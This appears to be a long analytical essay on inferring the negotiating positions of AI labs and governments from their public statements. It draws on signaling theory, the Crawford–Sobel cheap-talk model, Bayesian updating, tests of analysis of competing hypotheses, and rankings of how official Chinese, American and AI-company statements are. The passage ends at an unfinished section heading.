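# Reading strategic signals in official and unofficial statements by AI labs and governments

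## What public statements can reveal about a negotiating position

A negotiating position consists of what a party wants and the least it would accept. Parties tend to state what they want publicly and keep the minimum private. When an AI company tells lawmakers that it opposes a licensing law, everyone learns its preference, but perhaps only a few executives know whether it would accept licensing in exchange for, say, protection from lawsuits. Analysts in governments, research institutes, newsrooms and rival firms try to infer that minimum from what the party says, where and when it says it, and what it leaves out. Diplomats have read each other this way for centuries. Applying the practice to AI is newer and involves companies as well as states.

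Parties often have reason to mislead others about what they would accept. Taking a firm line may win a party better terms, because the other side offers more when it thinks the party is ready to walk away. Sounding reassuring may lower a rival's guard, because few people spend money defending themselves against someone who looks harmless. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) sorts the signals that states send by the direction in which the sender has reason to mislead. In coercive bargaining, a state exaggerates how far its goals conflict with the other side's by sending signals of resolve, most plainly threats. In reassurance, it understates the conflict so that the other side will not arm against it or try to hold it back.

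A bargainer can exaggerate both the content and the intensity of its goals. Yoder distinguishes content (how far apart the two sides' ideal outcomes are) from intensity (how much a party cares about each additional bit of what is in dispute). A government that demands an end to every export control on advanced chips may want only some of them lifted, and may also care less about those than it implies. An analyst who scales the demand back to a plausible size has corrected for exaggerated content but may still overestimate the intensity.

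A soft public statement can also mislead more dangerously, by hiding a readiness to fight. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining in which a state that is ready to fight sometimes hides this, because announcing it would give the other side time to prepare. In the model, some wars happen that a plain statement would have prevented.

The problem is hard, even for honest people, because everyone in the negotiation knows about these incentives. As Quek (2021) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a person cannot credibly signal private information when others know that the person has an incentive to bluff.

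### Signals, indices and the cost of talk

A signal is a statement or act meant to change what others believe about the sender. An index is evidence about a party that it cannot easily fake or did not produce for show. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis* (Snyder 2000) describes his indices as evidence too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. A lab's post about how seriously it takes security is a signal, while the number of security engineers on its payroll is an index.

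Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A lab could do this too: once its managers learn that outsiders count its openings for safety researchers, they can advertise jobs that they are in no hurry to fill. An index is most reliable before the party knows that anyone is looking at it.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies a similar contrast to AI developers. "Natural" signals come from an organization's ordinary activities. "Artificial" signals are actions such as agreeing to undergo outside audits or publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. The paper argues that people who write about AI companies mostly attend to stated commitments, as though they could demand them. Analysts often have no such leverage over a lab, but they can still observe its routine conduct.

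Economists and political scientists sort signals by cost. Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. A costly signal is a statement or act for which the sender pays now, or will pay if it goes back on it. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI governments and companies, and counts political and reputational prices as well as money. (The kinds of cost behave differently, and sorting them is a job of its own.)

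A costly signal is informative because it costs some senders more than others. The standard example is the economist Michael Spence's model of education, which Sobel (2007) describes in *Signaling Games*. Employers can see a degree but not ability. If able people find a degree easier to get, it is evidence of ability even when the coursework is useless, because less able people would not find it worth the effort. Yoder stresses that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but may cost an honest one nothing.

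Trager uses a $100 example to distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. If I pay $100 to send you a message, and you infer something from my willingness to pay, I have sent a costly signal. If the message is free but you react to it by taking $100 from me, it is still cheap talk, even though I lose the same amount. Free messages can carry information because the listener's reaction can still leave the sender worse off.

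Snyder treats Jervis's "signals" and "indices" as early names for cheap talk and costly signals. That is roughly right, but analysts do better to distinguish indices from costly signals, because a costly signal is meant for an audience and an index need not be. For example, a lab that signs a ten-year electricity contract because it expects to need the power reveals its expectations without trying to communicate them.

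### How free words can inform

Many scholars have doubted that adversaries' words are worth much. Trager quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who considered an adversary's words easy to say and "not inherently credible". This doubt is justified in some settings. For example, all job applicants will say they are good workers if asked, so their answers don't help an employer choose between them.

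In a slightly different case, Trager imagines an employer hiring for two jobs, a well-paid one for a pilot and a worse-paid one for a flight steward, with no way to check candidates' claims about their flying experience. The candidates' answers are still informative, even though lying takes no effort, because an inexperienced candidate who lied would end up flying the plane, and both the candidate and the employer want to avoid a crash.

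In Trager's historical case, the two sides had no such obvious common interest. In the fall of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that "a lasting weakening of Austria" would be contrary to German interests. From then on the Russians reckoned on German support for Austria, and one Russian diplomat wrote that Russia dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because of the warning. By the usual theories, the Russians should have learned nothing from it. The message was private, so no public would have punished the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, for backing down, and the phrasing was too noncommittal to put much of a reputation at risk.

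Trager's explanation is that the message was risky even though it was easy to send. A threat can damage the whole relationship, and the threatened state may find new allies or start arming. Germany would have been foolish to run that risk over an issue it cared little about, and the Russians could work this out. One case cannot show how often diplomacy works this way, but it does show that a statement can be informative even if it is only words, delivered in private.

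### The Crawford and Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how much a statement can convey when the sender can say anything without penalty. In its model, the sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on it. The two want somewhat different things, and both know that the sender can say anything.

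Suppose an official must decide how much public money to put into computing power for AI research. The official's ideal amount is a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and the official initially thinks every value equally likely. A lab knows the state, but the official does not. The lab also wants more spending when the state is higher, but its ideal amount is always 0.05 above the official's. The official knows this difference, which is called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount chosen and its ideal amount.

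If the lab reported the exact state and the official believed it, the lab could always gain by exaggerating slightly, so exact reporting would not last. When the state is 0.40, the lab wants the official to believe it is 0.45, so it reports 0.45. The official, knowing the bias, could subtract 0.05 from every report, but then the lab would add 0.10, and the adjustments would never settle.

If the lab can say only "low", "middle" or "high", exaggerating means jumping a whole category, which may overshoot the response it wants. A game theory lecture from fall 2025 published by MIT OpenCourseWare derives where the categories must fall. At the border between two categories, the lab must be indifferent between them, or it would shift the border. If neighboring categories were equally wide, a lab at the border would always pick the upper one, because its own ideal is a little above the border. To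 make the lab indifferent, the point halfway between the official's two responses must move up by the bias. With the lower response fixed, the upper response must move up by twice the bias. The official responds with the midpoint of the category, so the top of the upper category must move up by four times the bias.

Each category is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 wider than the one below it, so three categories have widths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. These add up to 1, so *x* = 2/15 and the cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15.

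| Message | State lies between | Official's best response |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
| "Middle" | 2/15 and 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "High" | 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

Suppose the state is again 0.40 and the lab would like 0.45. Saying "middle" gets it 0.30, which is 0.15 too little, while saying "high" gets it 0.73, which is 0.28 too much. The lab therefore truthfully says "middle" out of self-interest.

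A fourth message is not possible. The widths would have to be *x*, *x* + 0.2, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.6, and the increments alone add up to 1.2 on a scale of length 1. In general, *k* messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). For two messages the limit is 1/4, so once the bias reaches 1/4 the lab cannot credibly distinguish even "low" from "high", and the official learns nothing from what it says. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that communication takes this form of intervals, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still stands.

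The vague message is the most precise one the listener has any reason to believe, so its vagueness need not be evasion or bad drafting. An official who hears nothing will choose 0.5, with an expected squared error of about 0.083. With the three vague messages, the error drops to about 0.016, a reduction of about four fifths, even though the lab is self-interested and can send any message without penalty. If the bias rises to 0.2, only two messages remain, with the cut-off at 0.1, and the error is only about a quarter lower than if the official heard nothing.

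Statements are also more precise when they go against the speaker's known leaning. The lab wants more money, and its "low" places the state in a narrow band, while its "high" covers more than half the scale. A lab's admission that it could live with a given rule should therefore count for more than its objection to another.

A babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's words have nothing to do with what it knows and the receiver ignores them, exists however close or far apart the two sides' interests are. If an official has decided that labs always say the same thing, a lab has no reason to say anything meaningful, and events will never correct the official's cynicism. The model shows that talk can inform when interests are close enough, but not that any particular lab and official have reached an equilibrium where it does.

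The model is also much simpler than a real negotiation. The official knows the lab's bias precisely, while an analyst of real statements has to guess it. The model has one listener, but a public statement reaches several, who want different things. Haggling over a price is also closer to pure conflict than the computing example is, and Trager notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. But few negotiations are pure conflict. Both sides usually lose something if the talks collapse, and that shared stake makes some of their talk informative.

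### Why a threat is easier to believe than a reassurance

One might expect resolve and reassurance to be equally hard to convey, just with the sign flipped. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder.

Public statements tend to reveal resolve better than peaceful intent, partly because a state that means to stand firm can say so publicly and stake its reputation on it without losing anything, since it never planned to back down. A state that means no harm usually has to give something up to show it, such as weapons or a chance to expand, which leaves it more exposed to other states. Peaceful states therefore hold back from such concessions, which makes it easier for less peaceful states to look like them. Voters don't help much either, because a public that punishes a leader for abandoning a threat may not mind when the leader breaks a promise to a rival.

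Changes in power make a state's good behavior harder to interpret. A weak but rising state behaves well whatever its long-term aims, because misbehaving early would provoke stronger states to act against it. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had done little to upset the existing order. American observers could not conclude much from that, since a China with hostile aims would have had strong reasons to act the same way. Threats from a rising state are easier to interpret, because a state that is already willing to fight will become more willing as it gains power.

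What a gesture is about also matters. A bargainer wants the other side to know which issues it cares about most, because it wants concessions on them. A state with hostile aims would like its unfriendly acts to seem to be about something minor.

Yoder's argument is about states, and it rests on theory and a survey of mechanisms that other scholars have proposed. Yoder grants that how often each mechanism occurs is an empirical question. But Patell and Guest (2026) encounter the same problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* when they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that intended to do so would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Even a sincere government can be replaced, or can change its mind once it has the power. A company's promise about how it will behave once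 it has far stronger systems deserves the same skepticism, for the same reasons.

Threats and reassurances often arrive together. Yoder cites Schelling's observation that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also means "and if you do, I won't". A lab does both when it warns that it would leave a market if a bill passed and adds that it would stay under an amended version. It probably has more reason to exaggerate the warning than the reassurance.

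### Who is speaking about AI, and over what

Four kinds of sender matter most. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They bargain with governments over regulation and the terms on which armed forces may use their models. They also bargain with governments and one another over pacing, meaning how fast anyone should build more capable systems. The US government is on the other side of many of those talks, and it also decides which advanced chips may leave the country. The Chinese government wants access to those chips and has its own interest in what American military AI will be able to do. The European Union bargains mostly as a regulator, over what companies must do to sell in its market. Incident notification, a commitment to tell someone else, such as a regulator or rival government, when an AI system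 has caused serious harm or come close to it, comes up in all of these negotiations.

CSET notes that companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of their home governments. Foreign readers may not see this difference. Patell and Guest note that the US military has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and that rivals might believe labs and the state have close ties even where few exist. They quote a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed human players at Go, which found that the researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Readers in Beijing could therefore take a chief executive's remark aimed at Congress as something close to a statement of national intent.

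Public statements would matter less if outsiders could see what each party had. During the Cuban missile crisis, American spy planes could photograph the launch sites. But according to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which photographs could not show. With AI, outsiders are unsure of both capabilities and intentions. A trained model is a file that its owner can keep unreleased indefinitely. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that the same general model serves civilian and military ends, so outsiders can infer little from its existence about how a state intends to use it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* adds that AI development is so complex that outsiders may struggle to judge whether a company has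 kept its promises.

AI development offers little to photograph, so statements make up more of the evidence. They also matter because, as Patell and Guest argue, rivals are unsure whether a decisive AI advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it against them. Given that doubt, even imperfect reassurance might raise a rival's confidence enough to keep it from doing something drastic. Small changes in what officials say could then have large effects. But the scarcity of other evidence also makes it easier to shade the truth, because there is less to check statements against.

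An analyst begins with a question that a statement could help answer, then asks how far the channel commits the institution and compares the wording with the institution's earlier statements. Only then does the analyst work out whom the statement is for, which gives the likely direction of the bias, and weigh what the sender gives up or risks by making it and whether the sender's conduct matches it. Silence and timing come last because they are where a keen reader most easily finds a message that nobody sent.

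## Setting the question before reading the statement

The analyst first turns a general curiosity about the sender into a question with a definite answer. "Does this government want to cooperate on AI?" is too vague, because almost any statement could be read as a yes. A better question names an offer and a date, such as "If another government proposed in writing that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents, would this government sign by the end of June 2027?"

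The analyst then writes down two to four rival positions that the sender might hold, with a starting probability for each, and notes what a sender in each position would say, leave out and do. All of this should be on paper before the analyst reads the statement closely. For an invented government, the sheet might look like this:

| Position | Starting probability | Would say | Would leave out | Would do |
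|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept notification | 30% | Which incidents it has in mind, or which office would take reports | Conditions on unrelated subjects | Send technical staff to the talks |
| Wants talks, would not commit | 50% | Praise for dialogue and shared responsibility | Who would notify whom, and how fast | Send diplomats only |
| Opposes notification | 20% | Warnings about interference and spying | Incidents altogether | Postpone or downgrade meetings |

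The starting probabilities should come from something other than the statement, most obviously the record of similar offers. If about three in ten governments in comparable positions have accepted comparable arrangements, 30% is a reasonable start. Some people doubt that anyone can attach a probability to a one-off event. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the counterargument that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it is depends on which events it is compared with. Two analysts may well choose different comparison groups, but if both write down their choice, they can at least see what they disagree about.

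A position missing from the sheet can't gain probability, however well the evidence fits it. Scobell and He (2026) write in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* that the Trump administration assumed in April 2025 that tariffs of 125% would hurt China enough to make it give in. China responded with tariffs of its own and restrictions on rare earths. Scobell and He think Chinese leaders cared more about not looking weak at home than about the economic damage. They wrote with hindsight, but a sheet that listed only "gives in quickly" and "gives in slowly" would have left out that explanation.

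### Statements that every position predicts

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one position than under another. If a statement is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1, and the statement should not change what the analyst believes, however striking it is.

In *Is China Planning to Attack Taiwan?*, Heath (2022) points out that all Chinese leaders since Mao have regularly talked about Taiwan the way Xi Jinping does. Xi said in 2019 that the island "must and will be reunited with China". Jiang Zemin declared in 2002 that the Taiwan question "must not be allowed to drag on indefinitely", and in 2012 Hu Jintao called reunification "an irresistible historical process". In 2022 many observers cited Xi's words as a sign that war was becoming more likely. Such statements sound alarming because the subject is alarming, but a leader would make them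 whether or not he was planning an invasion, so they are weak evidence that he is.

A large body of evidence can have the same defect. *GroundWork* (2026), a paper on software that helps people argue from documents, gives an example in which an analyst writes two opposed five-year judgments about dependence on China for magnets. The software finds the relevant evidence and marks how each piece bears on each judgment. Much of it describes conditions that both judgments share, such as limited domestic capacity, so it can't separate them. The analyst now knows to look for evidence on whether other countries can expand magnet production fast enough, which would separate them.

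### Working out the numbers

Suppose the invented government's spokesperson says it is "ready to discuss procedures for reporting serious AI incidents". The analyst judges that this statement had a 60% chance if the government would accept notification and a 20% chance if it would not (the second and third rows of the table, 70% together). The likelihood ratio is 3.

Out of 100 governments like this one, 30 would accept, and 18 of those make the statement. Of the 70 that would not accept, 14 make it. So 32 governments make the statement, and 18 of the 32, or about 56%, would accept. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The statement is three times as likely from a government that would accept, so the starting odds of 30:70 are multiplied by 3 to give 90:70, and 90/160 is about 56%. The same likelihood ratio would give 75% only if the analyst had started at 50%.

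The ratio of 3 is a judgment. A ratio of 2 would give 46%, and a ratio of 5 would give 68%. An analyst who can't choose between 2 and 5 should report the whole range.

People can learn to do this better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts worked on similar problems before and just after a short lesson in how to lay them out. Their probabilities fitted Bayes' theorem better afterwards. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) add in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the share of analysts who always chose the option they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. The study didn't test whether the improvement lasted.

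### When the sender repeats itself

The government's ambassador might then repeat the spokesperson's line, and a state newspaper might print it. If the analyst counts all three statements as fresh evidence, each with a ratio of 3, the odds become 30:70 times 27, a probability of about 92%.

But all three may have been working from one approved text. In that case, the ambassador and the newspaper would have repeated the spokesperson's line whatever the government's real position was. Each repetition then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 56%. Ten news articles that quote the same briefing also count as one piece of evidence.

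Many real repetitions fall somewhere in between. Suppose a government that would accept notification has an 80% chance of repeating the line a month later, while one that would not has a 60% chance because it is more likely to let the subject drop. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 4/3 and raises the probability that the government would accept notification from 56% to 63%. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely each kind of government was to repeat the line after saying it once.

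### Common mistakes

Readers often mistake bureaucratic accident or routine for a plan. Heath recalls reports from the early 2000s that China had "secret plans" to invade Taiwan by 2020. The date came from a set of development goals timed for the Communist Party's centenary in 2021. Scobell and He likewise describe Chinese policy as mostly reactive, and reject the idea that the regime has a meticulous plan for world domination.

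Accidental omissions also limit the likelihood ratio. Suppose one meeting summary in five omits a usual phrase because a new official drafted it or someone cut it for length. Then even a government that would never drop the phrase on purpose has a 20% chance of omitting it, so the ratio can't exceed 5 (100% divided by 20%), however deliberate the omission looks.

Another mistake is to treat an institution as a single actor. Scobell and He use "Beijing" as shorthand for the most senior party leaders, but they stress that officials in the party, the state and the military are actors too, as well as audiences for what the leaders say. It can matter a great deal which body is involved, as when American intelligence reported that Xi had told the military to prepare options against Taiwan by 2027. Heath infers that he probably did so at the annual meeting of the Central Military Commission, which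 can only prepare and carry out strategy that the party's top civilian body has already set. If so, the order to prepare was not a decision to attack. In an AI company, the lobbyists, the safety researchers and the chief executive may want different things from the same bill, so the positions on the sheet should be those of whoever would make the decision.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, or give too much weight to, evidence for what one already believes. In an experiment by MITRE (2004), an American research organization, people's prior beliefs significantly affected how they judged new evidence in a complex task. An analyst who thinks a lab is insincere can take its conciliatory statements as public relations and its hostile ones as candor, so that nothing the lab says counts in its favor. If the sheet gives sincere and insincere labs different chances of making a conciliatory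 statement, the analyst has to revise the probability that the lab is sincere when it makes one.

Building the positions after reading is harder to notice. An analyst who has just read a puzzling statement might decide that the government is courting Washington while calming its own generals. This explanation fits the statement because the analyst made it up to fit. It may still be true, and it can go on the sheet with a modest probability, but the analyst should test it against the next statement.

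### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a formal version of this sheet, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. The analyst draws a table with rival explanations across the top and evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and drops the items that fit all of them equally. The analyst then counts only the inconsistencies, and the explanation with the fewest ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future events to watch for. Heuer called the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

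Under both Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and Bayes' theorem, evidence that fits every explanation is useless for choosing between them. ACH's scoring rule is harder to defend, because it ranks an explanation that closely fits nine pieces of evidence and clashes with one below a vague explanation that clashes with none, such as "the government is keeping its options open." The method also ignores how likely each explanation was before the evidence was considered.

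Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. A random half were trained in ACH for half a day and told to use it. Everyone then had to identify which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, using 12 facts about him, figures for how common each trait was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. In the ACH group 36% chose the right tribe, against 33% of the others. The difference is negligible, and neither group did much better than guessing. Only 12% of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 52% of the others.

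ACH did help people consider how well each fact separated the tribes. Twenty of the 25 who used it did so, compared with eight of the 25 who did not. But only five of the ACH users followed its rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. The study therefore tested ACH as trained people actually use it. With 25 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

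The tribe problem came with exact figures, which analysts of real statements never have. Karvetski and Mandel used a task closer to ordinary work. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, with evidence expressed in words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no correct answers, so they measured whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. The ACH group did no better than the group with no technique, and it gave extra weight to evidence that favored neither side. Readers of diplomatic statements can make the same mistake, because a text that mentions incident notification can feel like evidence that a government will accept it.

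Karvetski and Mandel also recount an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that a worksheet based on Bayes' theorem did not improve accuracy or deal with correlated evidence. But accuracy improved a lot when the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to be consistent, for example so that they added up to 100%, and averaged them across people. An analyst with two or three colleagues can do both in a few minutes.

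Newer tests have not supported the method. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert told 159 mock expert witnesses, at random, that they were working for the defense, the prosecution or the court, and had half of them use ACH. According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a review in an online library of reasoning techniques, ACH had no significant effect on how credible the participants found the witness or which evidence they selected. The same review describes a 2025 experiment with 222 law students in which ACH made the students more confident in their judgments about a suspect's guilt but no more accurate.

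Supporters such as Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argue that these techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. That is a fair reason to keep the table as a record that colleagues can check. None of the experiments involved reading a government's or a company's statements, so they can't show how much a table helps there. Still, nobody should trust a conclusion more because it came from a table, and the inconsistency count is best left out.

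### What a usable estimate looks like

A usable estimate has a probability, a date and an event that would show it wrong. For the invented government, it might be: "As of today, there is a 56% chance (range 46% to 68%) that this government would sign an incident notification agreement if someone formally offered one by June 30, 2027. If it refuses a written offer with no unrelated conditions, this reading was wrong."

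The condition "if someone formally offered one" is needed because a government can be willing to sign something that nobody ever proposes. If no offer came by the deadline, the analyst would learn nothing about whether the estimate was right. The analyst should therefore also watch for an event that could happen without an offer, such as the government naming an office to receive incident reports.

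Numbers also convey probability more clearly than words. *Likely* may mean 55% to the writer and 80% to the reader. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports an experiment with 1,202 online participants, who agreed more on what an assessment meant when it included numeric ranges than when it used only words.

Heath's article on Taiwan meets the third requirement well. It lists what China would probably do if it were preparing for war, including stockpiling, training party officials for their wartime duties and holding mass rallies, so readers can check later whether any of it has happened. But Heath calls the evidence that China is seriously considering an attack "weak", which readers could take to mean a 2% chance or a 20% chance. If the article had given a probability and a deadline, readers could also have scored the forecast. Scoring many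 forecasts is the only way to learn how often such readings prove right.

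## Deciding how official a statement is

A statement's authority is how far it commits the institution behind it. If a government's foreign ministry formally offers to set up incident reporting and later refuses, it has to explain the change. If a columnist in a state newspaper made the suggestion, the ministry can call it one writer's opinion.

The same words can therefore have different likelihood ratios in different channels. Suppose a government that would accept incident notification has a 30% chance of formally endorsing it this year, while one that would not has a 5% chance. A formal endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the analyst's probability that the government would accept from 30% to 72%. Friendly newspaper commentary is more common under both kinds of government, because the ministry risks almost nothing by it. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the ratio is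 1.5 and the probability rises only to 39%.

A highly authoritative statement may reveal little. An internal memo that nobody meant to publish doesn't commit the institution to anything, but it may be better evidence than any press release of the minimum the institution would accept.

### China's ladders

In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, published by the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller (2013) sort Chinese statements on foreign disputes into three hierarchies, each ordered from most to least authoritative.

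| Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | "Commentator" article |
| Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Ministry spokesperson's statement | "Observer" article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Spokesperson's comment at a press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

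*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, so its editorials represent the party leadership, but most of what it prints, including news reports and articles by named individuals, does not. When Chinese media publish a leader's remarks, they are always authoritative because officials have vetted the text. When only foreign media report them, analysts should be more careful, since no Chinese official has checked the wording or the translation.

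China moved up this ladder during its border crisis with Vietnam. In July 1978 regional officials protested about border incidents. A vice foreign minister raised them in August and September, and the foreign ministry began protesting in its own name in late October. In November *People's Daily* moved up to editorials, with sharper warnings. China issued a government statement, the highest form, on February 17, 1979, the day it attacked. But Beijing also moved up the ladder four times over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004 without then using force against Taipei. A statement high on the ladder therefore shows that Beijing takes a dispute seriously, but not what it will do.

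The official status of commentaries published under pen names is harder to judge. Some *People's Daily* articles carry the byline Zhong Sheng (钟声), which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) reports that the China scholar Michael Swaine first called such articles "quasi-authoritative", then reclassified them as "at best" the more prominent part of the non-authoritative press. *Global Times*, a more bellicose paper owned by *People's Daily*, ranks lower still. In 2016 *The Guardian* based a headline on a *Global Times* editorial, reporting that "state media says" China should plan to take Taiwan by force.

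Much of this ranking comes from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China. She co-wrote the 2013 study, and The China Project's guide relies on an account she gave Swaine. She has also argued, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, that the old methods still work despite sweeping changes in Chinese media. Her ranking has long been in use, but these sources amount to little more than one expert's opinion.

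The ranking matters for AI. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. *People's Daily* replied on September 16 with *技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路* (钟声, 2026), roughly "Politicizing technical questions is an old trick of American hegemony". It rejected the charge, asked for dialogue, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but neither the request nor the threat bound the government. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *《人民日报》：人工智能不是大国的专利*, attributed the views to *People's Daily* in its headline and named the Zhong Sheng byline only in the text. On September 24, Trump gave Xi a state dinner in Washington. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed at that summit to set up a channel for communicating about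 AI incidents.

Readers can usually tell how official a *People's Daily* piece is from its byline. The paper's website lists editorials and commentator articles separately from pen-named columns such as Zhong Sheng and Huan Yu Ping (2026), which covered global AI governance in July of that year. In June, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) described a *People's Daily* commentary on AI as one of Beijing's clearest statements yet on AI's place in the relationship. That may well be right, but "a *People's Daily* commentary" can mean anything from an editorial to one contributor's article.

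Social media accounts linked to state media rank below all of these. Yuyuan Tantian, for example, is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and, according to investingLive's *US recently reached out to China for tariff talks* (2025), generally reflects state-sanctioned views. Trivium China's *China indicates willingness to talk trade* (2025) reports that a CCTV-linked account said on May 1, 2025 that the United States had "taken the initiative" to contact China about tariffs. The post presented Washington as the side asking for talks without a ministry having to make that claim.

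### American statements

American statements have no such clear order, but they can be ranked by who has to answer for them. Signed instruments come first: treaties, statutes, executive orders and signed agreements. Some are harder to undo than others, since a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Fact sheets come next. The White House issues them in its own name after staff have checked them, but nobody signs them, and when they describe a meeting with another government, that government's account may differ.

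Presidential remarks and posts are harder to rank. They come from the person with the most authority, but often nobody has vetted them, and the president can contradict them the same evening. Trump's spoken remarks on AI guardrails are an example. Political scientist Eric Min thinks fears that Trump's 2017 tweets would commit the United States to war with North Korea were overblown, partly because the secretaries of defense and state were making more measured statements at the time. A remark deserves more weight once a fact sheet or a department repeats it, because someone has then chosen to turn it into policy.

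A cabinet member's interview commits the department more than it commits the president, who can disown it. An anonymous briefing commits nobody, and readers often can't tell whether the speaker runs the policy or lost the argument over it.

A statement's authority also has little to do with its importance. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to CCTV News, he said that "artificial" suggests something fake, while the technology is real. The order has the highest level of authority, but an analyst learns almost nothing from it about what Washington would accept in a negotiation.

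### Statements from AI labs

For a lab that sells securities to the public, regulatory filings are the most official statements, because the company and some of its officers can be sued over false ones. Lawyers write with those lawsuits in mind, so the filings list even unlikely risks. A warning that new regulation could hurt the business therefore doesn't show that the company expects the regulation or would fight it. Private companies may have no public filings.

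A frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, comes next. The lab issues it in its own name, and outsiders can compare it with what the lab does. How far it commits the lab depends on who can change it. If executives can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, it is closer to a statement of current intentions. A framework that a law requires the lab to follow ranks higher.

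Ordinary company posts also carry the company's name, but they often describe aims too generally to commit the company to anything specific. Executives' personal essays are less official still. A chief executive's essay is good evidence of what the person who would make any deal thinks, but it doesn't bind the board or a successor.

In the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that they were converging. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing in the *Financial Times*, favored an international forum led by the United States. Jack Clark,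 an Anthropic co-founder, called Hassabis's plan "excellent". Clark's praise is less official than Amodei's essay, and it isn't good evidence that Anthropic would settle for voluntary reviews. Better evidence would be what the company's lobbyists ask for once a bill has specific clauses.

Employees' posts and resignation letters don't commit the company to anything, but a post by a safety researcher can show that people inside disagree with the official line. A resignation letter is usually more serious than a complaint from someone who stayed, because its writer has given up a job. The writer may still have seen only part of the company, and may be bound by confidentiality. Leaked documents are also among the least authoritative sources, although a leaked budget can be a good index.

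### What unofficial channels are for

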